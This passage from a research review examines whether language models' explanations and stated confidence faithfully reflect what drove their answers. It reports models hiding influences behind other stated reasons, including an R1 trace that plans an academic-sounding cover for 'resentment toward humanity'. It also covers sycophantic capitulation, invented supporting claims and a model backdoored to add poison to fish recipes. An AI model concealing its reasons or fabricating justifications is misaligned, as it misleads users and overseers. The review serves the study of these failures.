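| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 95.2% |

On average, the models withheld an extreme hint 92% of the time. They usually gave another reason, such as that the list was meant to cover diverse fields. Toning down the language or replacing hatred with a stated wish to deceive people barely helped.

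The control shows that the method can recognise disclosure, but anyone asked why Newton is missing from a list of 20th-century scientists would give the same reason as the model without seeing its thinking. A harmless but arbitrary reason would have been a better control, because an outsider couldn't guess it.

In at least one case, R1 clearly had access to the information but didn't report it. Its thinking before the reply referred to its "personal resentment toward humanity", included a note that it couldn't reveal this, and contained a plan for an academic-sounding explanation. However, the conversation began with an instruction that the model's thinking was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. If the main experiment used the same instruction, the model may sometimes have failed to report an influence because it was following that instruction.

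Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations, the lists of numbers inside the model, using directions that represent sycophantic, evil and dishonest behaviour. While the model wrote its reply, its average position along the sycophancy direction was 0.37 when it withheld an extreme hint, 0.29 when it disclosed one and 0.21 when there was no hint. Just before the reply began, the average was 0.25 for withheld hints and below −0.25 in each of the other two cases.

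The second result is interesting because the difference appears before the model starts its reply, but it doesn't show that the model was deceiving anyone. A direction associated with sycophancy may also respond to ordinary politeness or an awkward question. Qwen3-8B disclosed only about 1% of extreme hints, so the disclosure group is very small. The dishonesty direction had the weakest of the three peak correlations, and all three peaks come from the most extreme items on the researchers' list. The researchers also didn't test whether suppressing any of the directions would make the model disclose more.

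### When someone misstates the choice

In a choice blindness test, an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Many people don't notice, and explain why they preferred the option they had rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a version of this on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model picked the better of two responses and explained why. Wu then told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger.

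DeepSeek-V3, for example, chose response B over response A. It wrote that B was an attempt to steer a conversation towards a solution, and that A was unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told the model that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused and relevant, and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But the models could catch the error by rereading their original choice and explanation, which were still in the conversation.

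Wu therefore ran another version in which the first reply contained only the choice. R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This suggests that R1 had been comparing the statement with its written reasons, not recalling what it preferred. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models. Six stayed close to perfect, and one became more accurate.

The models that stayed accurate don't provide evidence of an internal trace either, because their choice was still visible. They could have read the label, or compared the two responses again and reached the same verdict. A test that ruled out both explanations would have to hide the label and use responses so evenly matched that comparing them again couldn't recover the first choice.

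Wu also described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This is a reason for caution about self-reports, because a question like "Why did the remark persuade you?" already suggests an answer. A model that accepts that answer may be agreeing with the questioner, whether or not the remark had any effect.

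### Descriptions that would fit any model

A buyer might instead ask a general question, such as whether the model is easily swayed by praise. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models answer such questions. They measured how 12 models, three of which were versions of other models with reasoning switched on, behaved in nine evaluations. These covered behaviors such as giving in to a user's objections, misusing tools and lying under pressure. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations.

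The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
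| Average of what other models say about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of how other models actually behave | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself matched its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers matched better, but that comparison isn't quite fair because averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. In a more direct check, a model's answers fit its own behaviour only slightly better than they fit other models' behaviour, with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.25.

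Similar behavior across the models doesn't explain this result. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that almost none of the variation in how well models handle different subjects is model-specific, but nearly all of the variation in tests of whether agents follow company policies is. The models therefore had distinctive behavior to report, but what they said about themselves mostly didn't reflect it.

Models did answer differently about themselves in one respect. When a high rate would be bad, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that denies being swayed by a remark may therefore be giving a flattering description of AI assistants. This could help explain why models in the earlier study of moral choices so often recognised a cue but denied that it had affected them.

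The most capable models weren't detectably better at describing their own tendencies, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. Describing a tendency is also a different task from explaining a single answer. A model might be unable to report how often praise sways its answers, yet still correctly report that praise swayed a particular one.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

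Other experiments have found that models know things about themselves that outside observers don't. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, and the result held when the researchers swapped the models' roles.

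But a model can predict its own answer without being able to identify what caused it. If asked whether it would choose Arden, it could work through the choice internally and report the result. A second model using this method would predict the first model's choices less accurately, because it would make some of them differently. The first model's advantage wouldn't show whether the remark affected its choice.

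Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for reasons, using preferences that no outsider could guess. They invented 100 customers, each shopping for a different kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. Each customer gave five attributes random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The experiment went like this:

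1. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each customer, without ever showing them the weights.
2. They had the models make new choices for each customer and estimated the weights that those choices implied.
3. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.
4. They compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.

The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights behind their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For copies of the models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because no session contained both choices and reports.

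The researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that they cite as the best result for people. For 100 new customers whose preferences the models had to imagine, the training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second result is harder to interpret because common sense could guide both the imagined preferences and the reports, and the researchers didn't test how well another model could guess those preferences.

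Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model could then report the preference accurately without examining how it chooses, just as a person can state a rule they have learned. The reports also describe a customer's general preferences, not what decided any one purchase.

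Researchers can also train a model to reveal habits it has picked up. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied versions of a Qwen model with hidden behaviours, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to others. Their method finds a direction in the model's activations associated with the behaviour, then trains a small add-on to keep that direction active while the model describes itself. The method detected all seven behaviours they tested.

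An earlier add-on, trained on a range of other models, worked perfectly on some of these behaviours and failed on others. Where it failed, it reported nonexistent behaviours more than 95% of the time. The new method roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it needs the data that produced the hidden behaviour. It helps find out what training has done to a model, but doesn't identify which part of a prompt led to an answer.

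### Noticing a change that leaves no text

The strongest evidence that models have some access to their internal states comes from experiments that change those states directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced the method. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations. On some trials, Lindsey then added the pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as text in all capitals. The model sometimes reported the injection and named the concept. An outsider reading the conversation could not have detected the injection.

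The ability is unreliable. Wu reports that the best models succeed only 20% of the time. Lindsey also warns that even when a model detects and names the concept correctly, it may make up the rest of its response. For example, the experiment doesn't confirm a model's claim that the thought felt loud or intrusive.

A model could also seem to detect injections just by saying yes often. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues therefore compared trials with and without an injection. The models detected a moderate share of injections and never reported one that hadn't happened. They did best in the role of an assistant, which suggests that the ability depends largely on the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The detection rate also varied by concept, falling below 32% for 258 of the 500 tested.

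A model may also contain information that contradicts its answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation and later asked a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters whether anything had happened. It answered yes 0.3% of the time, but its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final ones. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

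So a model may be able to detect something even when it answers "no". The document also helped the model tell which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, but the model's answers carried only about a third of the information needed to identify the concept every time (1.05 of 3.17 bits).

### From an injected concept to the reason for a choice

These results fall far short of answering the buyer's question. A model could detect that someone had added "all capitals" to its activations without being able to identify how that concept affected its later choices. The remark about Arden is also an ordinary part of the brief, so a model that has read it will have internal states that represent the remark whether or not it affected the choice. Detecting those states would show only that the model had read the remark.

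To answer the buyer, the model would need to detect the remark's effect. A researcher could test this with the two models compared earlier, which both choose Arden 70% of the time after reading the remark, although it influences only the first. The researcher could take runs in which both make the same choice and give the same explanation, then ask each model whether the remark made it more likely to choose Arden. An outsider would have to give the same answer for both. If the first model answers yes more often than the second, its self-reports may contain some information about its own decision, although the researcher would still have to rule out a general tendency to answer yes.

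## What stated confidence reveals about the basis of an answer

A model that can't reliably report what influenced its answer may still be able to report how sure it is. Users often ask a model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers call this verbalised confidence.

A stated confidence level is a single estimate of whether the answer is right, so it doesn't show which input decided the answer. A model could report "80%" whether it chose Arden because of its prices or because of the remark about its reliability.

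Confidence could still hint at an influence if it changed when the cue did. The obvious check is to compare the model's average confidence in Arden with and without the remark. But the remark also changes which runs end in a choice of Arden. Suppose the model picks Arden in 100 runs without the remark, with an average confidence of 80. Adding the remark raises its confidence in those runs to 84 and wins over 40 more, in which its confidence is only 60. The new average is

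(100 × 84 + 40 × 60) / 140 ≈ 77

So the average falls, even though the remark made the model more confident wherever it already preferred Arden.

A fairer comparison fixes the answer. The experimenter writes "Arden" as the model's answer to both versions of the brief, asks for its confidence each time, and then does the same with "Birch". Say the remark raises confidence in Arden from 70 to 82 and confidence in Birch from 70 to 74. Praise for Arden shouldn't make the model surer of Birch, so part of the rise must be general. If the praise itself moves the two numbers by equal amounts in opposite directions, its effect is

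½ [(82 − 70) − (74 − 70)] = 4 points

and the other 8 points of the rise for Arden have nothing to do with which supplier the remark favours.

This test only works for someone who already suspects that the remark affected the answer, and that person could learn more by counting how often the model picks Arden with and without the remark. Stated confidence would be more useful if the number from a single ordinary run indicated something about the answer's basis. Whether it can do so depends on how models produce the number.

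### Where the number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or assesses each answer automatically and retrieves the result if asked.

They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with the answers it had produced earlier. After each answer came a line break, then instructions for rating confidence, then a colon where the model had to give its rating. A model reads from left to right, so whatever it computes at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. The researchers then intervened on the model's activations in several ways:

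- They added the pattern that distinguishes high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, much as Lindsey injected concepts. This changed the rating when they added it at the line break or the final colon, but not at the token just after the line break.
- They overwrote the answer's activations with averages from other questions, which pushed confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought some of it back.
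- They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident answers, which partly disrupted the ratings.
- They transplanted activations at the line break from one question to another. A confident answer lost confidence when the donor was an unconfident one, and the reverse also held. Transplants between answers with similar confidence didn't cause these shifts.

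The effects appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon, which suggests that the model forms an assessment right after the answer and retrieves it later. In support of this, about 21% of ratings changed when the researchers blocked attention from the final colon to the line break, compared with about 10% when they blocked a neighbouring token as a control. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Most ratings stayed the same under every block, so there are probably other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe this one as the dominant route, not the only one.

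They also intervened just before the answer, at the position where the model computes the answer's first word, but none of these interventions changed the rating. The answer was already fixed in the prompt, so the interventions couldn't have changed the rating by changing the answer. But the result suggests that, once the answer is given, the internal state that led to it has little effect on stated confidence. Measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

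The remark about Arden has already affected the choice by the time the model writes "Arden". If the model's stated confidence comes from assessing that choice afterwards, it needn't reflect how the model chose. The model can reread the brief, so the assessment might still take the remark into account, but trivia questions can't test this because they have no brief.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise confidence in wrong answers. They took questions that two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, had answered incorrectly, and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. Everything else stayed the same. They measured the models' leaning towards high confidence as

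*D* = average logit of six high numbers − average logit of six low numbers

where the high numbers ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30.

If confidence tracked the truth, *D* should have risen when the right answer appeared. It did in some cases, but in others it barely moved or fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues traced the circuit using only the cases where *D* fell, in which the models were more confident in their own wrong answer than in the right one. The circuit therefore shows how a model can express confidence in an answer because it gave that answer, but it does not show that confidence never depends on whether the answer is right.

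The circuit was small, with 3,000 of the roughly 528,000 connections between components in Qwen. Cutting the circuit's connections removed 74% to 79% of *D* across the two models and two sets of questions tested this way. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and later layers.

The researchers then altered the ten most important components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. On one dataset, Llama's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.570 to 0.018. The models had already answered, so the intervention changed their confidence a great deal without changing any answer or anything that had produced it, which shows how loosely stated confidence is tied to the answer. The lower error doesn't mean that Llama got better at spotting its mistakes, because a model that gave every answer the same rating,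 equal to its overall accuracy, would have no calibration error.

### Opposite answers, similar reasoning

The most direct evidence on whether stated confidence reflects an answer's basis comes from *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a study in which models had to choose between a document and their own knowledge. The study used 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. Eight models were tested, counting Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice because each ran with and without extended thinking.

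Each question appeared under three prompts:

- In the conversation prompt, the model's own earlier answer came first, and then the user said they had found a source that contradicted it.
- In the own-knowledge prompt, the model had to rely on what it knew, with a warning that the document might contain errors.
- In the document-only prompt, the model had to answer from the document alone.

The models wrote their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave a final answer.

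On the obscure questions, the same model sometimes followed the document under one of the conversation and own-knowledge prompts but rejected it under the other. This happened in 71 pairs of responses, about a fifth of the usable pairs. Jeripity Venkata measured the embedding similarity of the reasoning in each pair, after removing phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Similarity averaged 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers and 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, compared with 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

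One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, who was a politician according to the document. In both responses, Claude described a Japanese amateur astronomer who had co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the document. In the other, it wrote that the document's claim didn't match what it knew, and rejected the claim. The similarity was 0.916, and Claude rated its confidence at 4 both times.

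Someone who read only the facts in this reasoning couldn't tell which answer Claude would give. But the similarity scores probably understate how informative the reasoning was. Most of the text recites facts about the subject that stay the same whichever answer Claude gives, and one sentence rejecting the document may barely change the embedding of a whole paragraph. The study also removed the phrases most likely to show which source the model trusted. Removing them was reasonable because the prompts themselves encourage different phrases, but the result applies only to the argument that remains.

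The sample is also small. Each model contributed between 3 and 13 of the 71 pairs, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed by a statistically reliable amount when its answer changed, with similarity falling by 0.132. GPT-4o's 12 pairs account for about two-thirds of the overall gap between 0.784 and 0.817. For the other models, there is too little data to tell a small change in reasoning from none. Three models exposed their hidden thinking, which varied more between opposite answers than their visible reasoning did, but mainly because of Gemini.

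Models also sometimes invented support for the document. When asked about "Load", which the document described as a platform game, Llama 4 Maverick insisted that a video game of that name existed. Among responses that followed the document, an automatic search flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15% of Llama's and 4% to 6% of the other models'. About 40% of the flags were wrong.

The model's stated confidence revealed slightly more about the basis of its answer than its written argument did. On the obscure questions, confidence was unrelated to how famous the subject was, but it was slightly higher when the model had known the right answer before seeing the document (*r* = 0.134). This relationship is so weak that if a model knew about half the facts, and we picked one it knew and one it didn't, its confidence would be higher for the known one only about 58% of the time.

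Confidence was more closely related to what the models did with the document:

| Final answer | Average confidence, obscure subjects | Average confidence, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the document | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| Neither followed nor rejected it | 3.70 | 4.42 |
| Gave the right answer instead | 4.42 | 4.84 |

On the obscure questions, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of following the document by about 0.62. But the models rated their confidence after reading the document and reasoning about it. A model that had already chosen the document's answer might give a low rating because the source was unfamiliar. Its low confidence would then be a result of that choice rather than a predictor of it.

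Claude seemed to be an exception. Across all prompts and questions, its confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether it followed the document (−0.02 without extended thinking and 0.01 with it), while the other models' correlations ranged from −0.16 to −0.23. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to opposite patterns under two prompts cancelling out. Claude tended to follow the document when it was unsure under the conversation prompt, but often followed it with high confidence under the own-knowledge prompt.

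The study's figures don't fit this explanation well. Claude's correlation was −0.587 for the obscure questions under those two prompts combined, but it should have been close to zero if the patterns cancelled. The reversal may exist only for famous subjects, which that figure leaves out. The document-only prompt may also be responsible, since models given that prompt followed the document about 98% of the time and were rating their confidence in the document. GPT-4o's correlation likewise weakened from −0.73 to −0.23 when the calculation included the famous subjects and the document-only prompt. Without separate figures for each prompt, we can't conclude that Claude's confidence works differently.

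### Raising confidence without adding knowledge

A weak link between confidence and knowledge is useful only if other factors don't affect confidence more. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that irrelevant text can change confidence substantially. They took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was. They then asked again with irrelevant text placed before the same problem and reasoning. The table shows how often the model gave the highest possible rating.

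| Text before the problem | Reasoning first written with nothing before it | Reasoning first written after a long irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% | 48.2% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| A conversation about other problems | 78.4% | 64.4% |

The reasoning was identical and Shakespeare's plays have no bearing on whether the solution is right, so the 28-point increase in the first column reflects only the added text. Irrelevant text also made the model less careful. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, compared with 21% without it. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote words like "wait" and "but" less often.

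A sentence or two added before a question can have a similar but smaller effect. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short comments before questions from eight tasks and gave the combined prompts to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some comments were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some flattering ("You are a genius") and some nonsense ("Square circles can run faster than triangles"). The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers.

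| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report the model's internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of comment raised confidence and weakened its link to the answer probabilities. Telling the model to report those probabilities made no significant difference. Tone may matter less than it seems, because a nonsense sentence raised confidence slightly more than criticism did. Only praise raised it clearly more than the nonsense sentence, by about 0.15 points on a 10-point scale, and the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance.

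These results show why the comparison at the start of this section needs the Birch runs. A remark about Arden is also extra text, which might raise the model's confidence in either supplier regardless of the remark's content.

Stated confidence was only weakly correlated with answer probability, even without added comments. Across 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions. The correlation was low partly because many models gave nearly every answer a similar high rating. The ratings still carried some information. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and weighted the votes by stated confidence, accuracy was 78%, compared with 73% for a simple majority vote.

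A model's own wording might also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, used regression to find phrases in the reasoning of seven models that correlated with higher or lower confidence. They measured confidence mainly as the probability of the chosen option, not as a stated number. In a version of R1, hesitant-sounding phrases such as "options hmm" correlated with higher confidence. "Really stuck" correlated with lower confidence, as one would expect, but so did "Pythagorean theorem", which probably just indicates a geometry problem.

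To test whether the phrases affected confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the ones associated with high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models, but it also fell in five when the models were told to use those phrases. If the phrases were responsible, opposite instructions should have had opposite effects, so the models may have been reacting to any instruction about their wording. In another experiment, the researchers gave no instruction but made the phrases less probable during generation, and calibration error fell in several models. This is better evidence, but to rule out a general effect of disrupting the text, they would also need to suppress equally common phrases unrelated to confidence.

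### Which answers give way

Uncertain answers should be easier to influence, because a cue of fixed strength changes the most decisions when the model is close to undecided. The remark in the supplier example raised the probability of Arden from 50% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. If the model had instead been 95% likely to pick Birch before the remark, the same multiplication would have raised the probability of Arden only from 5% to about 11%.

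This argument is about the probabilities of the answers, though, and stated confidence is only weakly related to those. Stated confidence would be a poor warning sign if it had no connection with what models do, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that the two are connected. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each chosen answer and the model's stated confidence in it. Then they asked the same questions with an option not to answer.

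GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when the calibrated probability of its original choice was 77%, and above that it usually answered. This probability predicted its decisions much better than question difficulty and other features did. In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after taking the answer probability into account. Stated confidence was worse than the answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it seems to carry some information about how the model will behave that the answer probability doesn't.

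The researchers also manipulated confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction in its activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions, and shifted the activations along it both ways. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

The effect is huge, but partly built into the method. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. A direction derived from that gap should change how often the model declines, whether or not it represents confidence in a broader sense. They also manipulated an internal signal, not the number a user would see.

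The best evidence on yielding to pressure comes from a study that recorded models' confidence before the pressure began. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over four rounds. After each round, they asked the question again separately to check whether the answer had changed. In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

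Models changed their answers sooner when their initial confidence was lower. Their confidence usually declined round by round before a change, while answers that did not change kept high ratings throughout. But even the answers that changed started at an average of 4.2 out of 5, so a single rating would often have looked reassuring. The decline was a clearer warning, but a user can see it only by asking repeatedly.

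Asking a model to state its confidence may also affect how well it resists persuasion. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, models resisted less when they had to state their confidence. If asking had no consistent effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The differences between models are more striking. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by an average of 19 percentage points, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often became more resistant. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a number might bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task might make it harder to keep the original answer, but they didn't test either explanation.

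Low ratings are also more useful for some models than for others. In the knowledge-conflict study, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document and gave a rating of 1 or 2 on 47% of the obscure questions under the conversation prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on only 1%, because it gave the top rating in about 91% of its responses. Flagging low ratings would therefore catch many of Llama's doubtful answers but almost none of Gemini's.

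Sometimes a model reports the relevant fact correctly but acts against it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text. They describe three cases where the model, asked in a separate session, correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen. More generally, its reported uncertainty about the maze fell as it settled on a move, but changes in what it reported didn't consistently explain why it came to prefer a particular move.

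A low rating gives the buyer good reason to run the brief again with parts of it removed, because if the model is only 55% confident in Arden, a small influence could have tipped the decision. The rating doesn't show which part to remove first, and it would be just as low if the remark had played no role and the difficulty lay in choosing between two sets of prices. A rating of 95% doesn't rule out the remark's influence either, because a remark that changes the model's answer may also raise its confidence.

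## Making explanations more faithful

Suppose the remark about Arden's reliability influenced the choice, but the model's explanation is "Arden has the stronger delivery record." Developers can try to make the explanation mention the remark, or to stop the remark from affecting the decision.

Whether it is better to disclose an influence or remove it depends on whether it should affect the decision. If a model favors women for nursing jobs, an explanation that states this is more faithful, but the employer still can't use the decision. If the explanation leaves out a price that ought to count, hiding the price from the model would make the decision worse.

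### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts on three models. They used Matton and colleagues' concept test, which correlates each concept's effect on the answer with how often explanations cite it. The table shows this correlation for 20 medical licensing questions, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

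| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step, then answer | 0.17 (92%) | 0.22 (78%) | 0.29 (44%) |
| The same, after ten worked examples | 0.21 (92%) | 0.15 (68%) | 0.28 (50%) |
| Answer, then explain | 0.06 (79%) | 0.15 (70%) | 0.42 (41%) |
| Choose which facts to see, then answer | 0.18 (86%) | 0.12 (61%) | 0.25 (45%) |

McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly affects faithfulness and that more accurate models tend to be less faithful, but 20 questions provide only weak evidence for either claim. The 90% interval for the first figure runs from −0.11 to 0.47, and only two of the twelve intervals exclude zero.

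The study also reports that accuracy stays fairly stable across prompts, which doesn't fit its own figures. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to answer before explaining lowered its accuracy by 13 points. A hospital that changed its prompts because of this study would risk less accurate answers, and the explanations might not be any more faithful.

Instruction tuning seemed to make explanations more faithful on the medical questions. With tuning, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.22 for the 70B model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the 8B model, though all four intervals include zero. McMillan and colleagues suggest part of the difference may come from the measurement. Untuned models often changed their answers after small edits and wrote rambling explanations, which the model judging them may have misread.

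### Rewriting the explanation

Another approach keeps the answer and asks the model to improve its explanation. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions and explained their answers, then used feedback to rewrite the explanations up to three times. The feedback was either the model's own written critique or a list of the five words in the question that seemed to matter most. The researchers then ran the word-insertion test.

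| Feedback | Explanations that left out a word that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| The model's written critique | 47.6% |
| Five words the model rated as important | 37.2% |
| Five words chosen by gradients | 36.3% |
| Five words chosen by attention | 36.0% |

The last two rows use attribution scores, which estimate from a model's internals how much each word contributed to the answer. The model's own ratings of the words worked almost as well. The model may be able to detect which words affected its answer, or the important words in a short question may be easy for anyone to guess. Having a different model choose the words would help show which is true.

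The word lists can also help explanations pass the test without making them more faithful. If "blue" changed the answer and appears on the list, the rewritten explanation will probably mention "blue" and pass. The other four words may have had no influence, but the test doesn't penalize mentioning them. As explanations grew longer with each round, omissions fell. Length can't fully explain the improvement, since written critiques added the most text but produced the smallest gain. Still, a test that also counted unnecessary mentions might show much less improvement.

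Attribution scores can also guide the first draft of an explanation. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues first extract the parts of the input that were critical to the answer, then use a separate network to steer the written explanation towards them.

*FaithLM*, by Chuang, Wang and colleagues, uses a different test: if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should shift the model's answer. But the contradiction also gives the model new information. If a model chose Arden over Birch because of price but cited delivery times in its explanation, telling it that Birch delivers faster could still change its answer. That would show that delivery times can affect the choice, not that they affected the original one.

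### Rewarding the right mentions

Training can penalise unnecessary mentions as well as omissions. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded text more likely:

1. The model answers a question, then answers it again after the researchers insert a random word or a suggestion such as "My colleague said the answer is C."
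2. If the two answers differ, the insertion counts as influential.
3. The model writes 16 explanations of the second answer.
4. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training raises the probability of explanations that earned more than the average of their group.

Half the insertions in the training data were influential, so always mentioning them would earn the same average reward as never mentioning them. The researchers trained two models on two tasks and measured *φ*, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, on new questions from those tasks and on two unfamiliar tasks.

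| Insertion | Model | Familiar tasks, before → after | Unfamiliar tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Suggested answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Suggested answer | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The training made explanations much more faithful on familiar tasks. Explanations also became shorter, and those that correctly mentioned an influence copied no more of the prompt than before, so the gains didn't come from repeating everything in it. On unfamiliar tasks, the training helped when the influence was a suggested answer, but hardly at all when it was random words.

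Cheah and colleagues also report that Llama, after training only on random words, reached 0.178 on suggested answers, and they take this as a sign that it learned a general rule. But their results table lists 0.178 for training on suggestions and testing on random words. For training on random words and testing on suggestions, it lists 0.057, up from 0.038 before training. If the table is right, there is little sign that Llama learned a general rule.

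The balanced data also inflate the scores, because *φ* tends to be lower when few details change the answer, as in most ordinary prompts. If 2% of details affect the answer, and a trained model mentions 80% of those and 20% of the others, only about 8% of the details it mentions will have affected the answer.

The researchers didn't measure whether the training made the answers less accurate. The reward applied only to explanations, but the training could also have changed the answers, because the same network produces both. The influence labels came from the model as it was before training, so an explanation could receive the full reward for describing a decision that the trained model would no longer make.

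One of their examples shows that a mention can be rewarded even if it reveals little. Qwen had to say whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It answered "no", but switched to "maybe" (option C) when told that a colleague had chosen that option. Before training, its explanation didn't mention the colleague. After training, it made much the same argument and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward, though it reads as if the model had reached the answer independently of the colleague.

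### Training an explicit statement

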